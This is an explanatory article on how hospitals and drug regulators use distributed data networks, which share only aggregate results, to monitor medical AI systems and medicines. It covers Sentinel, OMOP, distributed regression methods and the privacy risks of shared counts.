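# Monitoring AI behaviour across institutions that cannot share raw data

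## What is a distributed data network, and why would anyone watch AI systems with one?

A distributed data network is a group of institutions that keep their own records, run the same analysis on them and share only the results. Drug regulators have used such networks since the late 2000s to find harms from medicines already on sale. Hospitals are now starting to monitor artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same way, including programs that read scans or predict which patients will get worse. Many hospitals use the same product, but few are allowed to share their patients' records.

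Suppose one vendor's AI system reads chest scans in fifty hospitals. It misses 5 per cent of a certain kind of early tumour, and after a software update it misses 10 per cent. Each hospital sees forty such patients a year, so a hospital that used to have two misses now has four. That gives the hospital little reason to worry, because even with an unchanged system about one hospital in seven would see four or more misses in a year by luck. Across all fifty hospitals, the old rate predicts about 100 misses among 2,000 patients, give or take ten or so. The hospitals have had 200, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Privacy law, contracts or their own policies forbid the hospitals to send out patient records. But to detect the change, each hospital would only need to share how many such patients it saw and how many of their tumours the system missed.

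### Pool the records, watch alone, or send out the analysis

The hospitals could copy their records into one central database. They could each watch only their own system. Or they could keep the records where they are and send the same analysis to every hospital.

Pooling gives analysts the most flexibility. With individual records, they can change a definition and run everything again, trace an odd result to one patient, or look for something nobody thought of beforehand. But every institution has to hand over its records, and the more sensitive the records, the fewer institutions will agree. *Learning to Share Health Care Data* (Weeks and Pardee, 2019) describes how a group of American health maintenance organisations (insurers that also provide care) expanded into cancer research and found that a pooled database would need too much personal information. In 2003 they published a shared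 layout for locally stored data, and they passed programs around instead of pooling records.

A hospital that monitors its AI alone keeps its data on site, and its staff know the local quirks. If its deployment is large enough, it can learn a good deal this way. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports on a New York deployment of MedLog, a proposed standard log of every use of a medical AI system. The deployment covered 2.9 million records, and continuous monitoring showed that the match between predicted and actual risk varied with the clinical workflow. Most hospitals have no such monitoring. Radiology departments still mostly check their AI by reviewing a small number of hand-labelled cases after the fact, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*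 (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with a plan for surveillance after release.

A hospital working alone has few cases to study and no other hospital's results to compare them with. If its AI system's misses double, it cannot easily tell whether the vendor's update or its own new scanner is the cause. Fifty hospitals comparing results often could, since a faulty update should increase misses wherever the vendor installed it.

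Sending out the analysis keeps the records at home and still gets the large numbers, but it costs time, money and freedom to explore. One European network runs a pooled database and a distributed one side by side, which makes the trade unusually easy to see. EUROmediCAT studies whether medicines taken in early pregnancy cause birth defects, and Dolk, Damase-Michel and colleagues (2026), in *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, compare the two:

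| | Central database | Distributed database |
|---|---|---|
| Births covered each year | 650,000, in 14 countries | 900,000 with prescription records, in eight countries; for 300,000 of these, records of all births as well |
| What the analyst sees | Individual anonymised cases | Totals, and estimates specified in advance |
| Ethics approval | One for the study | One in each participating centre |
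| Programming | One programmer, centrally | A programmer in each centre |
| Usual cost of data | €30,000 | About €30,000 per centre |
| Searching for unsuspected harms | Quick | Complex, and still to be explored |

On those figures, the data for a ten-centre study cost roughly ten times as much as the data for a study in the central database. EUROmediCAT pays the extra because the records that cannot cross a border are often better than those that can. In Wales, the birth-defect registry's ordinary sources show a medicine other than vitamins and minerals in the first three months of pregnancy for 17 per cent of cases. Linking the registry to prescription records shows some medication in 45 per cent.

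A distributed network is also slower. During the pandemic, a group of institutions answered questions about COVID-19 patients by collecting counts and statistics from locally held records. The group could not answer in real time, according to *Privacy-protecting, reliable response data discovery using COVID-19 patient observations* (2021), because full automation would have required lengthy agreements between the institutions. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a question somebody can write down in advance, such as whether misses rose after the March update, but a distributed network is less suited than a pooled database to finding a kind of failure that nobody has yet imagined.

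### What a network consists of, and what can mislead it

Each institution in the network keeps its own records and is called a site. A coordinating centre writes the analysis, sends it to the sites and combines what they return. In Sentinel, the FDA's network for monitoring medicines, the sites are mostly health insurers and care systems. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* calls the sites Data Partners and the coordinating centre the Operations Center.

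One program can run at every site only if the records share the same format and vocabulary, which they never do at first. One hospital stores a diagnosis as a code, another records it in a doctor's note, and a third uses the first hospital's code for something slightly different. The sites therefore agree on a common data model, which is a fixed layout and vocabulary, and each site converts a copy of its records into it. The conversion is laborious, but each site does it once and then keeps the copy up to date, rather than starting again for every study.

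Each site returns an aggregate result, such as a count, an average or a model coefficient, which summarises many records without reproducing any of them. *Developing the Sentinel System* (Behrman, Benner and colleagues, 2011) gives a typical example, the number of new users of a drug who go on to have a particular outcome, grouped by age, sex, other treatments and state of health. Sites could still fetch a patient's full record from their own files when they needed to confirm a diagnosis.

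Interpreting the results is harder than collecting them, because the same analysis can give different answers at sites that differ in their patients, practice, recording or equipment. This variation is called site heterogeneity, and it can be very large. Dolk and colleagues report that, among the registries that feed EUROmediCAT's central database, the share of birth-defect cases with a recorded early-pregnancy medicine ranges from 4 per cent in one Polish registry to 42 per cent in the northern Netherlands. The Dutch registry interviews mothers and, with their permission, checks prescriptions, so much of the gap probably reflects differences in record-keeping rather than in how many women use medicines.

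Confounding is a misleading association that arises when the groups being compared already differed in something that affects the outcome. If a hospital uses its AI system only at night, when patients are sicker and fewer staff are working, patients whose scans are read with the system will have worse outcomes than those whose scans are read without it, even if the system does no harm. Adding data from forty-nine more hospitals that do the same makes the false result look more certain.

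AI systems also drift, meaning that their inputs, outputs or accuracy change over time. *RAISE* (2023), a paper on the safety of AI in radiology, lists causes such as new scanners and scanning sequences, shifts in the patient population and changes in diagnostic standards. Guardrails can catch failures in individual cases, but many effects of drift appear only across a whole population of patients.

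When the accumulating numbers cross some threshold, the network has a signal, a statistical alarm that calls for investigation but does not by itself establish harm. Drug safety specialists are strict about this distinction, partly because a search across hundreds of medicines and dozens of birth defects will produce many associations by chance. EUROmediCAT therefore corrects for the number of comparisons and then has experts review the remaining associations. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about reports of side effects, which indicate only a possible link. A regulator that skipped the investigation might withdraw a drug that had caused no harm.

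People often confuse distributed data networks with federated learning, which also leaves records at the sites. Federated learning produces a new model. A server sends a model to each site, the site trains it further on local records and returns the changed parameters, and the server merges the changes and repeats the process. A monitoring network produces findings about how a model already in use behaves. This requires no access to the model's internals, provided the sites record the system's outputs and what later happened to the patients.

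The field uses the word "federated" for different things. Harvard Catalyst's *Unlocking Public Health Intelligence* (2026) reports on a 2026 symposium where a designer of a hospital query network used "federated learning" to describe studies across many centres, although his network sends out queries and gets back totals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) uses "federated" for a platform that monitored radiology AI at two sites of Britain's National Health Service, in a simulated clinical setting.

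### How drug regulators came to build these networks

Companies usually test a drug on no more than about 3,000 people before approval, according to Balendran and colleagues. If the drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial of that size has only about a one in four chance of including at least one case. The harm becomes visible after approval, when millions take the drug, so someone has to monitor for it then.

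For a long time the FDA relied mostly on hospitals, health professionals and companies to report problems with drugs. Janet Woodcock, who then directed its drug centre, conceded in Healthcare IT News' *FDA contracts with Harvard Pilgrim to bolster safety surveillance* that such reports could be incomplete or late. They also don't include the number of people who took the drug. Forty reports of liver failure would be much more worrying if 10,000 people had taken it than if ten million had.

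Section 905 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (*110th Congress Public Law 85*) required the FDA to set up active surveillance, meaning that the agency would search electronic health data itself. It listed Medicare records and private insurance claims among the sources, and set goals of covering 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. It also barred the system from disclosing identifiable health information. The FDA and its partners chose a distributed design, which the Act did not require, and Behrman and colleagues name privacy and security as key considerations in that choice.

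The FDA announced the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008. In 2009 it gave the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute a five-year contract for a pilot, Mini-Sentinel. By January 2011 the pilot could query data on more than 60 million people. The agency dates the official launch of the full Sentinel System to February 2016.

Several other networks are related to Sentinel. The oldest is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began in 1990. Weeks and Pardee describe its data as pooled, while *Distributed data processing for public health surveillance* (2006) mentions direct queries to data at the health plans, so it seems to have used both methods. OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) continues an earlier partnership between the FDA, the drug industry and a research foundation, and maintains that partnership's common data model,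 OMOP. PCORnet, which the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute started in 2014, put more weight on outcomes that patients report. Canada's CNODES held records on over 40 million people from eight jurisdictions in Canada and abroad at the time of *Network meta-analysis incorporating randomized controlled trials and non-randomized comparative cohort studies* (2015). DARWIN EU, the European Medicines Agency's network, also uses the OMOP model.

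### Monitoring algorithms as regulators monitor drugs

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher who then led the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, proposed treating algorithms the same way. At a meeting of the Health Care Systems Research Network in Portland, Oregon, somebody asked how medicine would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?*, Embí recalled answering that it would need something like pharmacovigilance, the established science of detecting and preventing the adverse effects of medicines. He called it algorithmovigilance. The audience was fitting, since this was the network of health maintenance organisations that had turned away from pooling data for its cancer research and whose data table names Sentinel later borrowed.

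Embí set out the idea of algorithmovigilance in a medical journal in 2021. In slides for a US government advisory committee, Embí (2024) defined it as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing adverse effects of algorithms in health care. His argument starts with drugs, which are approved after limited studies and then have unexpected effects in wide use. He told Mace (2021), in *Bias-Free AI and Algorithms in Healthcare Remain Elusive Goal*, that the only way to know about these effects is to look. Algorithms have the same problem, and because they learn from records of past care, they can also carry the inequities of that care into new decisions.

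Monitoring AI systems doesn't strictly require a distributed data network. Pharmacovigilance also uses case reports, and Balendran and colleagues want patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers to be able to file them for AI. But a report depends on somebody noticing that something went wrong. In the fifty hospitals, each missed tumour looks like the tumours that scan readers have always missed, so no single one would prompt a report about the software. Only the rate has changed, and detecting that takes counts from many places. Embí pointed to Sentinel and electronic health records as the more systematic way to monitor. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) still warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

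Embí treats the comparison with drugs as inexact. In the Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), he noted that algorithms, unlike many drugs, vary in how a hospital deploys them, who interacts with them, and where in the clinical workflow that happens. A tablet has the same contents in every hospital, but an algorithm with the same name and version number may take in different data in each one and reach a doctor's screen at a different moment. By 2026 he was at Vanderbilt University, where his team had built a monitoring platform called VAMOS. In a talk that April, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, he said that much of the analogy holds up but some of it certainly does not.

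In the same talk he gave an example of how a network might help. If another hospital running the same algorithm began to see a problem, perhaps because it treats more Hispanic patients, his hospital could learn of it and adjust before it had enough data of its own to detect the problem. Before adjusting, it would have to work out whether the problem came from the algorithm or from something specific to the other hospital.

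## How does one analysis run at many sites without pooling the records?

Sentinel's routine for answering a single question shows what a distributed analysis involves in practice.

### One Sentinel query from start to finish

One query from 2022 to 2024 began with a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell severely during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a benign growth of blood vessels. According to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), the FDA wanted to know how and why children use beta-blockers and how often they develop low blood sugar.

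The sites had done most of the work before the question arose, because each Data Partner keeps a copy of its records in the Sentinel Common Data Model. The model has separate tables for insurance enrolment, demographic details, medicines dispensed, medical visits, diagnoses, procedures and deaths, and one that links mothers to their babies. The enrolment dates matter because an insurer learns of a child's hospital visit only while it covers the child. Without them, an analyst could not tell a healthy child from one who had moved to another insurer.

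Whenever a partner refreshes its copy, it runs a program from the Operations Center that makes more than 900 checks before anyone can use the data for a study. Level 1 checks look for missing values, variables or whole tables. Level 2 checks look for contradictions between tables, such as a prescription for somebody who has no demographic record. According to the Sentinel Initiative, the partner explains anything the program has flagged and sends a report to the Operations Center, where staff do the Level 3 checks by comparing the new data with the previous version. For example, if diagnoses of low blood sugar had halved since the last refresh, the cause would more likely be a broken data feed than a real improvement in health.

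The FDA sends its study design to the Operations Center, which has a library of reusable modules in SAS, a statistical programming language. For a question like the one about beta-blockers, staff fill in the drug codes, the age range, the diagnosis codes for low blood sugar and how many days after a prescription to look for those diagnoses. The module that calculates how often an outcome occurs was used most between 2022 and 2024, in 38 analyses.

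In the process described in *Current Approaches for Distributed Analysis* (Platt and Paterson, 2024), each partner retrieves the program, runs it against its own tables and returns the output over a secure network. Someone at the partner reviews the code before it runs and the output before it leaves.

The output is usually a set of totals. Under Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners may send information about individuals when a question needs it, such as the date each person received a particular vaccine, but they first remove names and other direct identifiers. Totals can also identify people, since a count of one describes one person. The Operations Center combines the results and typically gives the FDA both the combined figure and each partner's own, usually without naming the partners. In the beta-blocker case, the FDA weighed the results with other evidence and approved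 a change to the drugs' labels.

As of April 2024, Sentinel's partners held records under 371 million patient identifiers, and 128.7 million people were actively enrolled. With data into 2025, those figures had grown to 405.0 million and 138.7 million. There are more identifiers than people in the United States because the records go back to 2000 and a person who changes insurer can receive a second identifier, as the Sentinel Initiative notes. The number of people actively enrolled matters more for catching a new harm, because the partners will record those people's next prescriptions and diagnoses.

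Running the analysis program takes only a small part of the total time. Canada's CNODES network piloted Sentinel's data model in four provinces, and Platt and Paterson report how long each stage took. Approval from ethics boards and data custodians took an average of 10 days in Ontario, 23 in Saskatchewan and 50 in Manitoba, while Nova Scotia committed to five. Running the study took about 14 days and pooling the results about three. Saskatchewan then needed 42 days to approve the release of small counts, which normally takes it seven to ten. Manitoba could not release small counts at all, so the network pooled the results there. The whole process took about 80 days for simple queries, excluding any time spent consulting the people who had asked the questions. The pilot never secured access to Quebec's data.

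### OMOP and the OHDSI community

Sentinel's data model reorganises records into standard tables but keeps the codes as the doctor or insurer recorded them. An analyst looking for cases of low blood sugar has to list every code that any partner might have used for it. OHDSI's OMOP model requires each site to translate its local codes into a standard set of concepts before any study begins. Platt and Paterson call Sentinel's model an "organizing" model and OMOP a "mapping" model.

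The Operations Center argues that keeping the local codes avoids losing detail in translation. Translation is useful for a network that spans many countries and coding systems, because the analyst names a concept once and the sites have already mapped their local codes to it. But a site that maps a code wrongly will repeat the mistake in every study that uses it, and an analyst who sees only standard concepts will find it hard to notice.

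The FDA pays for Sentinel, decides what to ask and has a contractor run it, whereas OHDSI is an open-source community of researchers. In OHDSI, an investigator at one institution writes a protocol and a script, usually in the statistical language R. Institutions that want to take part run the script on their own data and return summary statistics such as effect estimates. *ODAL* explains that running the script unaltered saves time and removes the errors that arise when each site rewrites it. This works well for research, but nobody can order a volunteer site to run a script by a deadline, so a regulator who needs an urgent answer would want firmer commitments. OMOP doesn't depend on volunteers, though, since DARWIN EU uses it under a regulator.

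Institutions can also work without a common data model by agreeing on a written protocol and each writing its own program to carry it out. Platt and Paterson say this approach allows more freedom in design and statistical method and builds expertise at the sites. It is slower and leaves more room for error. A common data model, by contrast, limits its users to the analyses somebody has already programmed and the data somebody has already converted. For example, the Canadian tables at first lacked laboratory results, vaccines and drugs dispensed in hospital.

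### Adding up counts and averaging estimates

The simplest analysis to run across sites is a sum. Suppose three hospitals use the same AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one month the alert catches 80 of 100 true cases at hospital A, 30 of 60 at hospital B and 5 of 20 at hospital C. Each hospital sends its two numbers to a coordinating centre, which adds up the cases caught and the total cases. The alert caught 115 of 180 cases, or 64 per cent, the same figure a pooled database would give.

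If the hospitals send only their percentages (80, 50 and 25), the centre can do little except average them, which gives 52 per cent. That is the average across hospitals, but it is the wrong figure for the share of patients the alert caught, because it gives C's 20 patients as much weight as A's 100. A network should therefore collect numerators and denominators even when it needs only a percentage.

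The centre can calculate the exact mean and standard deviation of waiting times across all sites if each site sends its number of patients, the sum of their waiting times and the sum of the squares of those times.

Counts can also account for differences between patients if the sites break them down by age, sex and illness. But the number of cells grows quickly. Eight age bands, two sexes and ten illnesses that each patient either has or lacks make 16,384 cells, most of them empty or holding one or two people. Counts that small are too sparse to analyse, and the table shouldn't be shared because it could reveal information about individual patients.

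One way out is for each site to carry out the whole adjusted analysis itself and return the estimate with its standard error, which measures how far chance could plausibly have moved it. The centre then takes an average in which the more precise estimates count for more. Statisticians call this inverse-variance meta-analysis:

combined estimate = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ), where wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

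Here bᵢ is the estimate from site i, sᵢ is its standard error and k is the number of sites. The standard error of the combined estimate is 1/√(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

For the sepsis alert, the standard errors are 4.0 percentage points at A, 6.5 at B and 9.7 at C, and the formula gives 67 per cent, nearly three points above the pooled figure. The standard error of a percentage shrinks as the percentage moves away from 50, so hospital A gets 64 per cent of the weight although it has only 56 per cent of the cases. If the alert had caught none of hospital C's 20 cases, the hospital's standard error would have been zero and its weight infinite. Analysts can avoid this, for example by adding half a case to each count or working on a different scale, but the estimate and weight for a site with very few events are still unreliable.

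Serious harms are usually rare, and meta-analysis can be biased when events are rare, so this matters for safety monitoring. Duan, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from local to global*, simulated studies of the time until an event and compared meta-analysis with a pooled analysis of the same patients. Meta-analysis had substantial bias when fewer than 5 per cent of patients had the event, and at 1 per cent the relative bias reached 20 per cent. Adding more small sites does not necessarily reduce the bias, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Meta-analysis still has advantages, since it needs only one exchange, any site can do its part with ordinary software, and everyone can see how much the sites' estimates differ.

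### Fitting one regression to everybody

Distributed regression fits a single model to all the patients while their records stay where they are. Suppose the network wants to know whether the sepsis alert misses more cases among older patients, after adjusting for kidney disease and hospital. A logistic regression predicts the chance that the alert catches each case, using one coefficient for each of these factors. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed results most probable. The computer starts with a guess, works out how far to raise or lower each coefficient, and repeats this until the coefficients barely change.

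Two quantities determine each move. The gradient is the slope, or how quickly the fit improves as each coefficient changes. The Hessian is the curvature, or how quickly that slope itself changes. Both are sums over patients, so each site can add up its own patients' contributions and send the subtotal. The centre adds the subtotals and calculates the next guess:

new β = old β + (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ)⁻¹ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

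In this formula, β is the list of coefficients, gᵢ is the gradient from site i, and Hᵢ is that site's Hessian with the sign reversed. For a model with p coefficients, the gradient has p numbers and the Hessian has p × p numbers, however many patients the site has.

In the simplest model for the three hospitals, the alert has the same chance of catching every case, and the only coefficient is the log-odds of that chance, log(chance / (1 − chance)). Each hospital's gradient is the number of cases caught minus the number expected under the current guess. Its Hessian is −(number of cases) × chance × (1 − chance).

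| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 80 of 100 | 30 of 60 | 5 of 20 | 115 of 180 |
| First guess, 50%: gradient | +30 | 0 | −5 | +25 |
| First guess, 50%: Hessian | 25 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| Second guess, 63.5%: gradient | +16.46 | −8.13 | −7.71 | +0.62 |
| Second guess, 63.5%: Hessian | 23.17 | 13.90 | 4.63 | 41.70 |

The first round moves the log-odds from 0 to 25/45, or 0.56, which is a chance of 63.5 per cent. The second adds 0.62/41.70, or about 0.015, which brings the chance to 63.9 per cent, or 115 out of 180. A single percentage doesn't need this method, but the same arithmetic works with thirty coefficients, where tables of counts fail.

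*A distributed regression analysis application based on SAS software* (Her, Vilk and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, built for Sentinel. The team tested it on public data, simulated data and records from three Sentinel partners, and compared the results with ordinary regressions on the pooled records. The coefficients and standard errors differed only by computer rounding error. Linear regression, where the outcome is a quantity such as length of stay, needs only one round because the curvature does not depend on the guess.

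Some partners had no licence for the SAS module that handles matrices, so the team rebuilt the calculation from standard procedures. Since every computer sits behind its own firewall, the programs exchange files through a shared server. The program at each partner waits for a file with the latest coefficients, runs its calculation, leaves a file with the results and waits for the next one. In one mode, staff can open each file before it goes out. Her and colleagues included that mode mainly to win partners over, and advise against it where the institutions already have an agreement to share summaries.

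Each round takes little computing but may take a lot of human time. Duan, Boland and colleagues needed six to ten rounds to reach the pooled answer in a simulation with four risk factors, and they expected larger models to need more. *PDA in Action* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies repeated communication as the most time-consuming part of multi-site studies. If a person has to approve every file, ten rounds mean ten approvals at every site, and each round has to wait for the slowest site.

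Institutions in the Netherlands and Taiwan have run a joint analysis without pooling their patient records. *Prognostic factors analysis for oral cavity cancer survival in the Netherlands and Taiwan* describes their distributed Cox regression, which models how quickly an event such as death occurs in patients with different characteristics. The institutions repeatedly exchanged summary statistics until the estimates settled. To keep each round manageable, the researchers measured follow-up in tenths of a year instead of days.

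A distributed analysis that exactly matches the pooled analysis also reproduces its mistakes. Distributed sites usually cannot tell when they are treating the same person. Jang, Radwan and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *Privacy-preserving causal mediation analysis using distributed electronic health record networks*, using linked records from ten Indiana hospitals. Of 32,146 patients with diabetes, 34.8 per cent had records at more than one hospital. The team estimated how much a group of diabetes drugs lowered a measure of blood sugar. The distributed estimate was almost the same as the one from linked records, but its standard error was 0.031 rather than 0.040. The distributed analysis had treated two records of one patient as two independent patients, which made its estimate look more certain than it should have. In simulations the problem grew as the overlap rose from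 10 to 30 per cent. A network that uses such standard errors to decide when to raise an alarm will raise too many false alarms.

### Getting close in one exchange

One-shot methods approximate the pooled regression without the long back-and-forth. ODAL, the method that Duan, Boland and colleagues proposed for logistic regression, works in three steps:

1. An analyst at a lead site, who has access to the patient records there, fits the model to them and sends the coefficients to the other sites.
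2. Each of the other sites calculates its gradient at those coefficients and sends it back.
3. The analyst uses the gradients to correct the lead site's likelihood function, which scores how well each possible set of coefficients fits the data, and then finds the coefficients with the best corrected score.

The corrected function, or surrogate likelihood, is

L̃(β) = L₁(β) + [g(b) − g₁(b)] · β

where L₁ is the lead site's log-likelihood per patient, b is its first set of coefficients, g(b) is the average gradient per patient across all sites and g₁(b) is the lead site's own. The lead site's patients supply the shape of the curve, and the other sites' gradients tilt it.

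If hospital A leads, it starts from its own rate of 80 per cent. At that rate the alert should have caught 48 cases at B and 16 at C, so those hospitals report shortfalls of 18 and 11. Spread over all 180 cases, their combined shortfall of 29 lowers the rate by 16 points, to 64 per cent. The method gives the exact answer in a model this simple. Once the model includes age or kidney disease, the result becomes an approximation, because the shape of the curve depends on which patients the lead site has.

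Duan, Boland and colleagues (2020) measured how accurate the approximation is in *Learning from electronic health records across multiple sites*. They tested ODAL1, in which sites send only gradients, and ODAL2, in which sites also send Hessians. For a model with 20 coefficients, each site sends 20 numbers under ODAL1 and 420 under ODAL2. In simulations, ODAL1's estimates differed from the pooled ones by less than 3 per cent and ODAL2's by less than 0.1 per cent. The team then used records from the University of Pennsylvania's health system to examine 100 medications for links with pregnancy loss. ODAL1 came within 10 per cent of the pooled estimate for 85 of the medications, and ODAL2 for 99. A 10 per cent error would seldom change a decision about a drug that triples a risk, but it could hide or create a small effect. ODAL2 seems well worth using unless the sites object to sending the extra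 400 numbers.

The original ODAL paper reported an even closer match on real records, with odds ratios that differed from the pooled ones by an average of about half a per cent. But the test was easy, because the researchers assigned some 35,600 pregnancies from the Pennsylvania system at random to ten imaginary clinics, which therefore differed only by chance. Real hospitals differ in other ways too. *Heterogeneity-aware and communication-efficient distributed statistical inference* (2019) makes clear that the basic method relies on the sites being alike, because it uses the lead site's curve for all of them.

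*Learning from local to global* tested ODAC, the counterpart for Cox regression, more realistically. Every site takes a turn as the lead, and the final estimate is a weighted average of the results. In simulations, the bias stayed below 0.1 per cent at every event rate, including the low rates at which meta-analysis was off by up to 20 per cent. On four real OHDSI databases, ODAC came within 5 per cent of the pooled estimate for 15 of 16 coefficients, and meta-analysis did considerably worse.

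The advantage with rare events makes sense because a site with two events can hardly estimate its own model, as meta-analysis requires, but can easily calculate a gradient at coefficients it has been sent. The lead site still needs enough events to give the curve a sensible shape, so a network looking for rare harms should choose a large site to lead or have several sites take turns.

Methods called "one-shot" can take more than one round of messages. *ODAC* (2019) reports that its method takes three, including one to set the starting values. *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm* reports that a related method, for outcomes that are mostly zero, such as the number of hospital stays in a year, needs two. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, so the sites can plan for it, whereas an iterative regression runs until it converges.

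Later versions relax the assumption that sites are alike. *ODACH* (Luo, Duan and colleagues, 2022) does this for the Cox method. *Distributed learning for heterogeneous clinical data* presents a one-round method for yes-or-no outcomes that allows each site its own event rate, and applies it to COVID-19 data from 230 sites. These methods still need access to patient records at one site. When the analyst has no such access, Duan, Boland and colleagues recommend returning to the exact, iterative methods.

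Most of this evidence comes from Yong Chen's group at the University of Pennsylvania, which developed the methods. The group counts more than 25 national and five international studies that have used its algorithms. *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space*, a review of the wider field, found 37 papers on distributed regression and related models, and their estimates were consistently close to pooled ones. The mathematics gives good reason to expect this for the exact methods. A network would do well to compare a one-shot method's approximation with an iterative fit once, on its own sites, before relying on it every month.

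### Measures that compare patients at different sites

Some common measures of an AI system's accuracy cannot be calculated by adding up a value for each patient. The best known is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score from the system than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calculating it across hospitals requires comparing every patient who has the disease with every patient who doesn't, including pairs from different hospitals, which no hospital can compare using only its own records.

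Averaging the hospitals' own AUCs can mislead. Suppose hospital A's cases all score 0.9 and its non-cases 0.7, perhaps because its patients are sicker or its laboratory equipment reads high. Hospital B's cases score 0.5 and its non-cases 0.2. Each hospital has a perfect AUC of 1, so the average is also 1, but B's cases score lower than A's non-cases. If all four groups are the same size, a quarter of the comparisons between cases and non-cases come out wrong, and the pooled AUC is 0.75. The average is more useful if each hospital sets its own alert threshold, because the separation within each hospital then matters most. If the vendor supplies one threshold for both, no setting will separate cases from non-cases at both hospitals, and only the pooled AUC reflects this.

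The hospitals can get close to the pooled AUC by sharing histograms. They agree on a set of score bands, for example 0 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.02 and so on, and each sends the number of cases and non-cases in every band. The centre adds up the histograms and calculates

AUC ≈ Σ cⱼ × (non-cases in lower bands + ½nⱼ) / (all cases × all non-cases)

where cⱼ and nⱼ are the numbers of cases and non-cases in band j, and the sum runs over all the bands. The centre knows the order of any two patients in different bands. For two in the same band it does not, and the formula counts such pairs as half right. The error can therefore never exceed half the share of pairs that fall in the same band, and the centre can work out that limit from the histograms themselves.

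Her et al. used a variation in which each site sorts its patients by score and divides them into groups of six or more. For each group, the site sends the average score and the number of patients with and without the outcome. On a small public dataset of 506 records, the AUC was within 0.1 per cent of the exact value. With about 5,000 records, the difference fell to 0.01 per cent. Groups of one would give the exact value but would require the site to send individual scores, which many Sentinel partners' policies forbid.

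Grouping distorted the Hosmer-Lemeshow test more. This test checks whether predicted risks match what actually happened. On the same 506 records, the exact p-value (the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the model were correct) was 0.0443, and grouping in sixes raised it to 0.0511. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, that changes the model's result from a fail to a pass. Anyone running a network that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold needs to know how much grouping could shift the result.

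## Does keeping records local keep them private, and what does the protection cost?

Keeping records at the sites stops anyone from copying a hospital's whole database. But the results that leave the hospital come from patients' records, and an attacker can sometimes use them to infer what those records contain. The attacker might be an analyst with a login, someone at the coordinating centre or another site, or a reader of the published tables.

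Good defences exist, but most remove information that a monitoring network needs. Suppose an AI system that recommends drug doses harms four patients in a year at each of twelve hospitals. The network has to find these 48 cases without exposing the patients.

### How counts give people away

If a hospital reports that one woman over 90 with kidney failure was harmed, her neighbours may be able to identify her. Many data holders therefore refuse to release small counts. The US agency that runs Medicare bars researchers from displaying any count below 11, or percentages or formulas that would reveal one, according to CMS's *Manuscripts & Publications*. If a hospital reports that 600 patients used the dosing system and 596 were not harmed, anyone can subtract to find that four were. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* also prohibits small counts that readers can derive from several tables.

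Researchers do this kind of subtraction for innocent reasons. Hungary's statistical database hides counts of one and two, and *Temporal Trends, Seasonality, and Regional Inequalities in Perinatal Mortality in Hungary, 2000–2023* recovered them by algebra wherever the published totals allowed only one answer. *Geographic variation in proportions meeting the waist circumference criterion* explains that Japan's health ministry sometimes prevents this by hiding a larger count along with the small one.

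Monitoring makes subtraction easier because the network repeats the same query. If a hospital's running total of harmed women over 80 is 14 in March and 15 in April, exactly one woman joined the list in April. Both totals are above the limit, but a nurse who remembers that month's admissions might know who she was.

An attacker with enough tables may not need any local knowledge. *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023), a paper on official statistics, warns that so many aggregate results can amount to individual records. Even a short list of counts can be risky. In *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025), the attacker knows all of a person's attributes except one sensitive one, and knows that nobody else in the data shares that combination of known attributes. Each published count gives an equation that the hidden records must satisfy. If only one value of the sensitive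 attribute fits all the equations, that value is proven. Otherwise, the attack estimates the most likely value. On US census data, the attack caught 14 per cent of true cases when tuned to raise a false positive for only one person in 1,000.

Other attacks, called membership inference, reveal only that a particular person's record is in a dataset. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, detected a person's DNA in a mixture when it made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The same idea works on the averages that genetic studies publish. According to *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, the attacker needs the person's genetic variants at more than 10,000 positions and compares the study's averages with those of a similar population. If the person took part, their data shifts each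 average very slightly towards their own variants, and over thousands of positions these shifts become detectable. The US National Institutes of Health responded by restricting the publication of such averages.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference attacks threaten privacy only under strict and often improbable conditions. It accepts that membership can be sensitive in itself, for example in a dataset from an addiction programme. Membership in a list of patients harmed by an AI system could be sensitive too. But a monitoring network that returns a few dozen counts gives an attacker far less information than 10,000 genetic averages would.

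### Rebuilding 250 records from averages

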